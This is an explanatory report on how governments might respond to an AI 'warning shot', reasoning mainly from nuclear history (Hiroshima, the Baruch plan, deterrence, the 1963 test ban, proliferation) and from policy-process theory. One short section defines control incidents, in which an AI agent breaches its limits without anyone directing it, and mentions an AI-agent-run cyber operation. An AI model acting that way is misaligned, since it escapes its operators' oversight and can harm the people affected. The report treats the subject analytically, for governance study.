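# How governments might respond to an AI warning shot, judged by pandemics, nuclear events and the AI incidents of 2026

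## What an AI warning shot is and how past disasters are used to predict the response

An AI warning shot is an event that makes a possible AI catastrophe widely visible without being that catastrophe. The term is common among people who work on AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that steer the development of AI) and worry about existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. No one asking a legislature to act can cite a past AI catastrophe, and the hope is that a warning shot would serve as an example. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that hosts much of this debate, argues that governments mostly regulate after the fact, so pauses, deployment restrictions and mandatory oversight may become open to discussion only once a concrete incident has changed how people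 see the risk.

In a short post dated 18 April 2022, *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"* ("x-risk" abbreviates existential risk), Ryan Kidd proposed looking at history and asked three questions. The first was whether we can infer the response to an AI warning shot from how governments responded to earlier candidates. He named two: COVID-19 as a warning of weaponised pandemics, and Hiroshima as a warning of nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. The second was what the fall in pandemic risk since COVID-19, if there has been one, suggests about funding for risk reduction after an AI warning shot. The third was whether events like Hiroshima by default trigger deterrence programmes, which aim to prevent an act by threatening a response that would harm the actor more than the act would benefit them, and whether such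 events give small actors (minor states, groups or individuals) destructive power out of proportion to their size.

The first part relies on two unstated inferences, one from COVID-19 to weaponised pandemics and another from weaponised pandemics to AI. No one has shown that COVID-19 was a weapon, so a government's behaviour in 2020 is only indirect evidence of how it would respond even to a weaponised pandemic. The third part raises a different worry, that a demonstration of power may attract governments as well as frighten them.

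### Which events count

Kidd defined a warning shot as an event that signals the potential for impending existential risk from AI in a "widely broadcasted manner" but is not itself an existential catastrophe unfolding. *Warning shot*, a reference page on the EA Forum, defines the term more narrowly as "a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by increasing concern about future catastrophes". The page classifies anything else that raises concern, even a persuasive book, as a "warning sign".

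*Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, lists this definition alongside several related terms. A "fire alarm" makes it common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable. A "trigger event" is a term from protest theory. A "Sputnik moment" is when a country realises that a competitor has a technology it lacks. Writers use several of these terms interchangeably, and a single event can fit more than one. For example, a country's regulators might well see a startling AI failure there as a warning shot, while its generals see it as a Sputnik moment.

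The definition of a warning shot determines how many past cases there are to learn from. AI Impacts describes twelve warning signs from other technologies and grades the harm each one did. Only COVID-19, listed because of the hypothesis that the virus escaped from a laboratory, did harm on a global scale, so a definition that requires a global catastrophe would exclude the other eleven. One of those is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which did harm "too small to measure".

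The narrow definition has a second problem, which is worse for forecasting. It counts an event as a warning shot only if the event raised concern and thereby lowered existential risk. A pandemic that killed millions and left governments no better protected would not count, so anyone who studied how governments respond to warning shots would find that they always respond usefully. Because a forecast must also take the failures into account, this report uses Kidd's wider definition from here on.

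A drawback of the wider definition is that it includes near misses, events that could have caused great harm but did not, and people interpret these in opposite ways. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, another forum essay, describes how some people conclude that the danger is real and closer than they thought, while others conclude that nothing bad happened and the danger is overblown. Its example is the occasions during the Cold War when commanders almost ordered a nuclear attack, which can be cited as proof of the peril or, by a sceptic, as proof that the system worked.

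The amount of harm an event does, and even its relevance, also do not determine how large the reaction is. The AI Impacts cases include mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that spread from cattle to people in Britain, and Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, which harmed nobody. Neither had much to do with the safety of genetically modified crops, yet AI Impacts connects both with a double-digit rise in opposition to such crops in many European countries between 1996 and 1999 and, eventually, a de facto moratorium in the European Union. This link is uncertain, because AI Impacts warns that it did not read all its sources thoroughly, and because two events with one shared outcome do not show which of them mattered, or whether either did.

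### Forecasting from a reference class

The method in Kidd's title is reference class forecasting. A reference class is the set of past cases whose outcomes serve to forecast a new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the idea in 1979 as a remedy for planners' optimism, and Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, set it out in steps for people who build railways and bridges:

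1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the comparison to be fair.
2. Find out how those projects ended, and so obtain a distribution of outcomes. The share that ended in a given way is the base rate.
3. Place the new project in that distribution, and move it away from the average only as far as evidence about this particular project justifies.

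Kahneman's own example is a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams he had known. He recalled that about 40 percent of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought the present team was slightly below average. The forecast from the reference class was therefore a 40 percent chance of never finishing and otherwise seven to ten years, adjusted slightly for the worse. The team ignored this forecast and finished after eight years.

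The expert knew all this when he wrote down his first guess, but he was thinking about the project itself (the "inside view") rather than about similar projects (the "outside view").

Reference class forecasting does fairly well in its usual field of building and transport projects. Britain was the first European country to make it mandatory for cost estimates in new government-sponsored transport projects. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found several comparisons that favoured the method, including a study of 420 completed building projects in Turkey. An Icelandic study found no clear reason to switch to it, possibly because forecasts there were already accurate. Critics dispute the theory behind the method. They attribute overruns more to complexity and honest error than to biased planners, and they object that a forecaster who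 looks only at outcomes learns nothing about causes.

Government responses to disasters are much harder to forecast than the cost of tram lines. Flyvbjerg conceded that the outside view may miss outcomes that lie beyond all precedent, and that a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both caveats apply to AI. Small samples also make base rates imprecise. If a forecaster accepts six past events as comparable and finds that two led to lasting preventive law, the base rate is one in three. But the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to about 78 percent, and that calculation generously treats the six events as independent draws from one population. Reclassifying a single case would move the base rate by 17 percentage points. It is also harder to agree on whether a government responded well than on the size of a cost overrun.

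People usually predict the response by analogy. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, suggests that humanity might respond to an AI warning shot as it did to COVID-19, which most people agree it did not handle well. A single case doesn't show the range of possible responses or how likely each one is. An analogy can still be useful if the forecaster knows why the earlier case went as it did and can check whether the same causes are present in the new one. That requires a theory of how events lead to policy.

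### How events become policy

The best-known candidate comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon started from the older "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises that model as one in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon sorted these elements into three streams, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream holds ideas and worked-out solutions, which people inside and outside government develop whether or not anyone currently wants them. The political stream holds things like the national mood.

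The streams usually run separately. Occasionally a policy window opens, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood coincide. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They invest time, energy and resources in a proposal and, when a window opens, persuade others that it solves the current problem.

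An event such as a warning shot acts first on the problem stream. It may also change the political mood, but drafting a bill takes time. If no workable proposal exists when the window opens, officials are likely to use whatever is available, including proposals drafted for some other purpose. Published lists of conditions for an effective AI warning shot reflect this. For example, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, includes the availability of a policy response.

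Kingdon's framework is easy to misuse. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, but their coders judged that only 334 applied it. They also repeat an earlier complaint that researchers use the same terms but define them differently. In hindsight, it is easy to assume that the window was open because a law passed. Researchers can guard against this by looking for the solution and its advocates in bills, reports and agency plans dated before the event. Another limit is that Kingdon built the framework to explain agenda-setting, meaning which subjects a government takes up. Scholars only later extended it to how laws are passed and carried out.

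A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that puts a problem on the policy agenda. Thomas Birkland compared four kinds in *After Disaster* (1997): earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he reported that most focusing events change the dominant issues on the agenda in their field. Interest groups may mobilise, and often try to expand the issue or contain it.

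Disasters differ in how much they change the law. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled some 10 million gallons of oil. Birkland found that public outrage at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, and the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarised.

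The two events differ in at least visibility and politics, so comparing them cannot show whether visible damage produced the law. The fourteen-year logjam also matters, because it implies that legislation was already waiting to pass. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was full. Birkland came to accept this criticism, writing in *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process* that his original models had concentrated on the attributes of events and left out the state of the policy and politics streams. Visibility is still a concern for AI, because a system that breaks out of its limits inside a computer network leaves nothing comparable to an oiled coastline to film.

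### Kinds of response and kinds of event

"The government responded" can refer to prevention, preparedness or emergency response. Prevention makes the next event less likely, through bans, licences and limits on research. Preparedness reduces the harm from the next event, through stockpiles, monitoring and plans set up in advance. Emergency response deals with an event already under way. For pandemics, restricting dangerous experiments is prevention, stockpiling masks and routinely testing wastewater are preparedness, and finding hospital beds during an outbreak is emergency response.

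Researchers who study natural disasters have less need to distinguish preventing a disaster from reducing its harm. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland uses "mitigation" for any action that would lessen the toll of such a disaster, which makes sense because nobody can prevent an earthquake. But people can choose not to build a reactor, a pathogen or an AI model. Kidd's phrase "risk mitigation funding" should therefore be split into spending on response and spending on prevention, because a country may spend enormous sums on an emergency and almost nothing on preventing the next one.

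People also disagree about which of these would count as success. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues for halting advances in general AI capabilities, and it treats a turn towards societal resilience as one way for a warning shot to fail. Money would go into defences, perhaps AI-powered ones, while development continued. Someone who expects defences to keep pace with the danger would call the same outcome a success. The historical record can show which kind of response governments tend to choose, but it can't settle this disagreement.

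The event itself may also be one of two kinds. In an AI-enabled attack, people use AI tools to do harm. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic partially disrupted a cyber operation of this kind. People had chosen the operation's aim, but according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an AI agent carried out most of the work autonomously. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line.) In a control incident, an AI agent takes a significant action that breaches its limits without an operator or attacker directing it.

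Governments have long experience with attackers, whom they can prosecute, sanction or threaten. After a control incident there is no enemy to threaten, and attention falls on the company that built or ran the system. Among the historical parallels, the anthrax letters of 2001 resemble an AI-enabled attack, while a reactor accident is closer to a control incident. Hiroshima fits neither category, because a government used a new weapon deliberately and it worked as intended. The distinction matters in practice because governments are already responding to the AI agent incidents of 2026.

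### Five questions for every case

To compare events as unlike as a bombing, a meltdown and a virus, one has to put the same questions to each.

1. **What happened?** This covers the cause and the harm, and also what the public could see at the time, which may differ a good deal from what investigators established later.
2. **What was ready beforehand?** Kingdon's theory directs attention to draft laws, existing agencies and people with a proposal in hand.
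3. **What did governments do within weeks?** Early measures show what officials could reach for quickly. Many are emergency response and lapse with the emergency.
4. **What law and money remained after about five years?** The interval is there to catch the pattern known as panic and neglect, in which spending jumps after a crisis and falls back within a few years. For the incidents of 2026 nobody can answer this before about 2031.
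5. **Who gained power?** Kidd asked about deterrence programmes and small actors, but the gains may also go to an agency with a larger budget, a company that sells the remedy, or a state that decides it needs the dangerous technology for itself.

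## Hiroshima and the spread of nuclear weapons

On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and on 9 August another bombed Nagasaki. Estimates of the deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Newspapers reported almost at once that a single bomb could wreck a city, but news of what it did to people came out more slowly. The American occupation authorities censored Japanese accounts of radiation sickness, and many Americans first read about it in detail a year later, in John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which filled an issue of the *New Yorker*.

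Nobody in 1945 could have taken Hiroshima as a warning of nuclear winter, though Kidd offered it as one. Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated in 1982 that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could darken the sky. In December 1983, when the world already had more than 50,000 nuclear warheads, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published estimates of the resulting cold, which they called "nuclear winter". The warning therefore came from computer models, and it may have had some effect. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said in 2000 that such models had been a great stimulus to him to act.

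Officials and scientists did understand in 1945 that the next major war could destroy dozens of cities and that other countries would probably learn to make the bomb. This is the warning that governments can fairly be said to have responded to.

### A plan to give up the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace proposals for controlling the atomic bomb back to 1944, before it was built, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged both Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made a good impression, but he had mainly given the impression that he might be a security risk. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union first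 tested a bomb four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

The bombing quickly turned these private memoranda into policy. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control, and in January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to achieve it. The American government needed a plan to present to the commission. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee that gave the task to five consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. One of them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. After seven weeks of almost full-time work, the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), soon known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

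*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejects a treaty that would ban the bomb and rely on inspectors to enforce the ban. A reactor that makes electricity can also make plutonium for bombs. If nations ran such reactors with only promises and inspectors to restrain them, each would suspect the others of cheating and be tempted to cheat first. The report traces the problem to this rivalry between nations, which inspection alone could not police.

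The remedy was to take the dangerous work away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do other research and run safer reactors under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because any uranium mine or separation plant outside the Authority's hands would be a violation, whatever its owners intended. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

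The plan relied on supplying national reactors with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is not possible. The plan also left the transition vague. The United States would disclose its knowledge and hand over its facilities in stages, with the design of the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that even the first disclosures might let a well-equipped country build a bomb in four years instead of five. It also told the Secretary of State that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date.

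President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed three things. He moved some mining and refining from the Authority to private industry. He added punishment for violations, which he said should be "immediate, swift, and sure" in his speech to the Commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Because the UN Charter let any of the five great powers veto punishment, he insisted that the veto not apply to atomic violations. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) judges that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, their scheme would have relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate penalties.

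The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that reversed the order of events. According to a contemporary press report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, its signatories would outlaw the bomb, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Only the United States had any stocks, so the three-month deadline applied to it alone.

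| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bombs | Given up late in the process, no date set | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Run by an international authority | Run by the authority, with more mining and refining left to industry | No international owner |
| Violations | Any unauthorised plant serves as an early alarm | Swift punishment, no veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

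### Why the talks failed

Baruch's opening terms asked the Soviet Union to give up secrecy before America gave up anything. The first step would be a survey of the world's uranium, which would reveal what the Soviet Union had. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Russians had two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have walked away after the survey having lost very little.

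The order Gromyko proposed was just as one-sided. The United States had been sending its soldiers home since the war ended, and according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, it would not give up the bomb, which balanced the Soviet army in Europe, unless there were adequate controls. If the United States had destroyed its bombs within three months, it would have had no way of knowing whether Stalin was building his own.

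Better drafting might have narrowed this gap, but inspection posed a harder problem, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have since analysed for arms control in general. Inspections have to reveal enough to expose a secret weapons programme without showing the inspecting side where to attack. If one side needs more inspection for reassurance than the other can safely allow, no level is acceptable to both. This was probably the case in 1946. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would in effect draw up a target list, and several American generals were arguing for a preventive attack.

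The public argument was mostly about the veto, which Baruch made his central issue. Time reported that delegates were privately calling his veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because only war or the threat of it could stop a great power caught building bombs, whatever the voting rules were. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause was essential, which left him little room to trade it away.

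The Soviet position shifted a little after Baruch's speech, though one official history, *The Manhattan Project*, holds that neither side budged an inch. In July Gromyko was still calling the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated, as N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. By November Stalin had approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The cables in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he did so because his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had told him that the Americans were scoring points over the lack of such a proposal. The inspectors would have worked within the system of the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

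The Commission adopted its report, including Baruch's clause on the veto, on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

Both governments had been making bombs throughout. The United States exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. On 21 June, two days after Gromyko proposed to outlaw the weapon, the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) set a new design bureau to work on Soviet versions of the two American types. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. A recollection from so long afterwards is weak evidence by itself, but the 21 June resolution supports it.

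Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that removing any one cause would not have prevented it. They think success would have required a radically different situation, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union content to be the junior power. They also warn that this is one case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American. Even so, the episode is evidence that a warning can fail despite alarm and a detailed plan. There was plenty of alarm in 1946, and people who understood the technology had written the most detailed plan under discussion. The problem lay in what Kingdon calls the political stream, because a policy window had to open in both Washington and Moscow.

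### What the bombing itself caused

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that created a Special Committee under Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the secret police. The edict gave Beria authority over uranium prospecting at home and abroad, a new industry to process the uranium, and the production of an atomic bomb. A special budget line would fund the work, and no outside body could ask questions about it. Under the last clause, Beria was also to organise foreign intelligence on American and other atomic work.

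The Soviet bomb project was already almost three years old when the United States bombed Hiroshima, so the bombing did not start it. The State Defense Committee's Decree No. 2352 (1942) had ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. According to a Wilson Center history of the espionage, by 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others had been passing secrets out of the American project, and Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, was drawing up the technical questions for the spies. Stalin knew well before Hiroshima that the Americans were close to a bomb.

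The bombing therefore made an existing programme larger and more urgent. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), argues that Stalin did not grasp the weapon's strategic importance until Hiroshima. The Soviet decrees fit that reading, since the government asked for a feasibility report in 1942 and ordered the creation of an industry in 1945. It is harder to say what would have happened if the Americans had only tested the bomb in the New Mexico desert. Stalin's spies would have told him that it worked. He might have spent less on his own bomb or started the large effort later, but he would still have had a rival with the weapon, and it is difficult to imagine him going without one for long.

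The American government also helped the Soviet bomb project by accident. On 12 August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the bomb was developed. General Leslie Groves, the American project's military chief, backed publication, partly to justify the cost and partly to define what scientists could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, copied the plutonium design used at Nagasaki. American planners had expected their monopoly to last several more years, partly because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium.

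Britain had begun a bomb project before the United States and then merged it into the American one. In August 1945 Clement Attlee, the new prime minister, wrote to colleagues that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city, though he still hoped for international control. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put American atomic work under a civilian commission and forbade sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. The government told Parliament sixteen months later, in an unobtrusive answer to a question. Margaret Gowing, the official historian, found that the ministers acted on an almost instinctive feeling that a great power should have such a weapon, and not in response to an immediate military threat. Britain tested its first bomb in October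 1952.

Five years after Hiroshima, there was no international control of nuclear weapons, and the money spent in response to this warning shot had gone overwhelmingly into building more of them. The United States had a domestic atomic law, about 300 warheads and a presidential order to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had its first few weapons, and Britain was building a plant to make plutonium. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one, even though the war had ruined the Soviet Union.

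### From monopoly to mutual deterrence

Kidd asked whether events like Hiroshima set off deterrence programmes by default. The reasoning behind deterrence was older than the bombing. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that a uranium bomb was feasible, that no shelter would protect against a German one, and that the best reply would be to threaten to use a similar weapon. Fear of a German bomb then drove the American project. A deterrence programme could therefore begin before anyone had demonstrated the weapon, because someone believed an enemy might have it.

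It took roughly another twenty years to build a working deterrent force, and for the first four only the United States had the bomb. The country had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. Its monopoly gave it less influence than American leaders expected. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, came to support negotiations over control of the bomb after finding that it did not help him in talks with the Soviets. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, had already argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the chief purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars rather than win them, which required the ability to strike back after an attack.

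Others concluded that America should attack while it still could. Generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The philosopher and pacifist Bertrand Russell also supported this for a time, at least as a threat. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why Truman did not attack. The public was tired of war, officials were overconfident about how long the monopoly would last, and an attack would probably have started a general war in which Soviet troops occupied much of Europe.

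The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly. The United States responded by developing a larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955. In 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that America might answer even a local attack with "massive retaliatory power". This threat was cheaper than matching the Soviet army soldier for soldier, but it became less believable every year because the Soviet Union was acquiring the means to destroy American cities in return.

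By the late 1950s both sides could do terrible damage by striking first, which was itself dangerous. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, explained why in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959). A country can deter attack only with the weapons that would survive a surprise attack, known as its second-strike force. If a surprise attack destroyed nine in ten of the victim's bombers, a fleet of 50 would have five left, which air defences might well stop, whereas a fleet of 1,000 would have 100. If both fleets are vulnerable, each side has a reason to attack early merely because it fears that the other is about to.

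To guard against a disarming first strike, the superpowers built many more weapons and made them harder to find or destroy, burying missiles in concrete silos and sending others to sea. The first American submarine with nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union also had large numbers of missiles in silos and at sea. Neither side could now hope to disarm the other. Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, called the standard "assured destruction". In 1968 he defined it as being able to absorb a first strike and still kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. This balance is the model for recent proposals for deterrence between states racing to build advanced AI.

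No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States also refrained in Korea and Vietnam, against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. The risk of drawing in China or the Soviet Union also mattered in both wars. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald attributes part of this restraint to a moral revulsion that began with Hiroshima. If she is right, the bombing made governments less willing to use nuclear weapons, even as it spurred them to build more.

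### Fallout, Cuba and the treaties of 1963

Two later events were closer to what people now mean by a warning shot. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, because a form of lithium they had assumed was inert fed the reaction. Fallout covered inhabited islands downwind, and the Navy did not evacuate the residents until two days or more after the test. Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members became ill, and the radio operator died that September.

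The public could picture the harm from fallout, first in contaminated tuna and later in the radioactive strontium that scientists measured in milk and children's teeth. A month after Bravo, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and within about a year more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons. American, Soviet and British negotiators began work on a test ban in 1958, and their governments stopped testing while the talks went on. In September 1961, seven years after Bravo, they still had no treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing that month, and the United States followed two weeks later.

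The second event was a thirteen-day crisis in October 1962. The United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade while his advisers debated air strikes and an invasion. He later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. He did not know then that the Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons, which an invading force would have faced. On 27 October American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one of the men on board, the captain ordered the torpedo made ready and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it, though historians dispute the details. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade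 Cuba. Kennedy had also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

The two governments reached agreements within a year of the crisis. Messages between their leaders had taken hours to send, decode and translate during the crisis, so in June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

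The near miss over Cuba surely helped bring about the 1963 test ban treaty, because it convinced Kennedy and Khrushchev that they needed to cooperate on something, but the main proposal already existed. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain had put forward a draft treaty covering the same three environments: the atmosphere, outer space and under water. In July 1963 the negotiators in Moscow needed less than two weeks to agree on a text. Without the Bravo test in 1954 and the nine years of argument about fallout that followed, there would have been much less for the crisis to speed up.

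The treaty did not cover underground tests, which seismographs of the time could not always distinguish from small earthquakes. Checking would have required site visits. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviets offered two or three. The negotiators avoided this dispute, a smaller version of the one in 1946, by banning only tests they could detect from a distance. The treaty was a success for public health but only a modest one for arms control. Fallout declined sharply, even though France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, and the public lost much of its interest once fallout had declined.

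Arsenals also kept growing. The United States had about 25,500 warheads in 1962 and the Soviet Union about 3,300, according to official American figures and estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. By 1968 they had about 29,500 and 9,400. Soviet leaders appear to have read the Cuban crisis as a lesson in what happens to the weaker side. The world total peaked at around 70,000 in 1986 and then fell, mostly through cuts made as the Cold War ended. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated it at about 12,200 in January 2025.

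### Fifteen to twenty-five nuclear states

In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. France had tested a bomb in 1960, and China did so in 1964. Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted a Non-Proliferation Treaty by 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons would promise never to acquire them and would accept inspection of their civilian nuclear plants. In exchange, they would have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested before 1967 would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

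The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which was far weaker than the Authority proposed in 1946. It checks plants that nations own, an arrangement that Lilienthal's consultants had declared inadequate. An example of what had worried them came in 1974, when India exploded a device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

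Only nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed its arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were left with Soviet weapons on their territory in 1991 and sent them to Russia. Other states, including Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil, pursued or explored building nuclear weapons and then stopped.

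It is unclear how much of this the treaty achieved. A country that doesn't want the bomb loses little by signing, so members' compliance doesn't by itself show that the treaty restrained them. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 statistical study and still found that members were less likely to seek the bomb. American policy also did much to limit the spread. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and it threatened to withdraw support from South Korea and Taiwan when it discovered their weapons programmes in the 1970s. Kennedy's forecast was also a conditional warning, which he used to argue for a test ban. It may have proved wrong partly because people believed it and took some of the measures that kept the count low.

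Knowing why nine states built nuclear weapons is useful to a forecaster, and Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) gives three explanations for such decisions. The first is security, where a state builds the bomb because a rival has it or may soon. On this account, the Soviet Union responded to the United States, China to the Soviet Union, India to China, and Pakistan to India. The second is domestic politics, where scientists, officers or politicians push for a programme that serves their own interests. The third is norms, where a state builds or renounces the bomb according to what it believes a modern and important country should do.

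Sagan thought the security explanation too easy, since a historian who knows that a country built the bomb can nearly always find a threat to explain it. India tested ten years after China did, which is slow for a state acting out of urgent fear, and Sagan gives more weight to the domestic troubles of its prime minister, Indira Gandhi. He reads France's bomb largely as a claim to great-power standing. The three explanations imply different effects from a frightening demonstration. If states build the bomb for security, Hiroshima was bound to spread it among America's rivals. Under the symbolic explanation, Hiroshima's effect depended on whether the weapon came to stand for prestige or for shame, and over the decades it has stood for both.

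### Small actors and the bomb

The spread of nuclear weapons did little to help small actors at first. The first five nuclear powers were the five with permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Israel probably assembled its first weapons in 1967, twenty-two years after Hiroshima. Of the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons, only Israel and North Korea are small by population or territory, and Israel is rich.

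North Korea, a poor country of about 26 million people, is the strongest case for Kidd's suspicion. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, hid part of its plutonium production from inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested its first bomb in 2006. Four American presidents have since failed to reverse this with sanctions, threats and summits. The Stockholm institute estimated that it had around 50 warheads in January 2025. Iraq and Libya gave up their programmes, and foreign forces later helped to overthrow their governments. North Korea's warheads give its government some protection that those governments lacked, and North Korean officials have drawn the comparison themselves. Its artillery, which could already devastate Seoul long before 2006, and China's interest in its survival also protect it.

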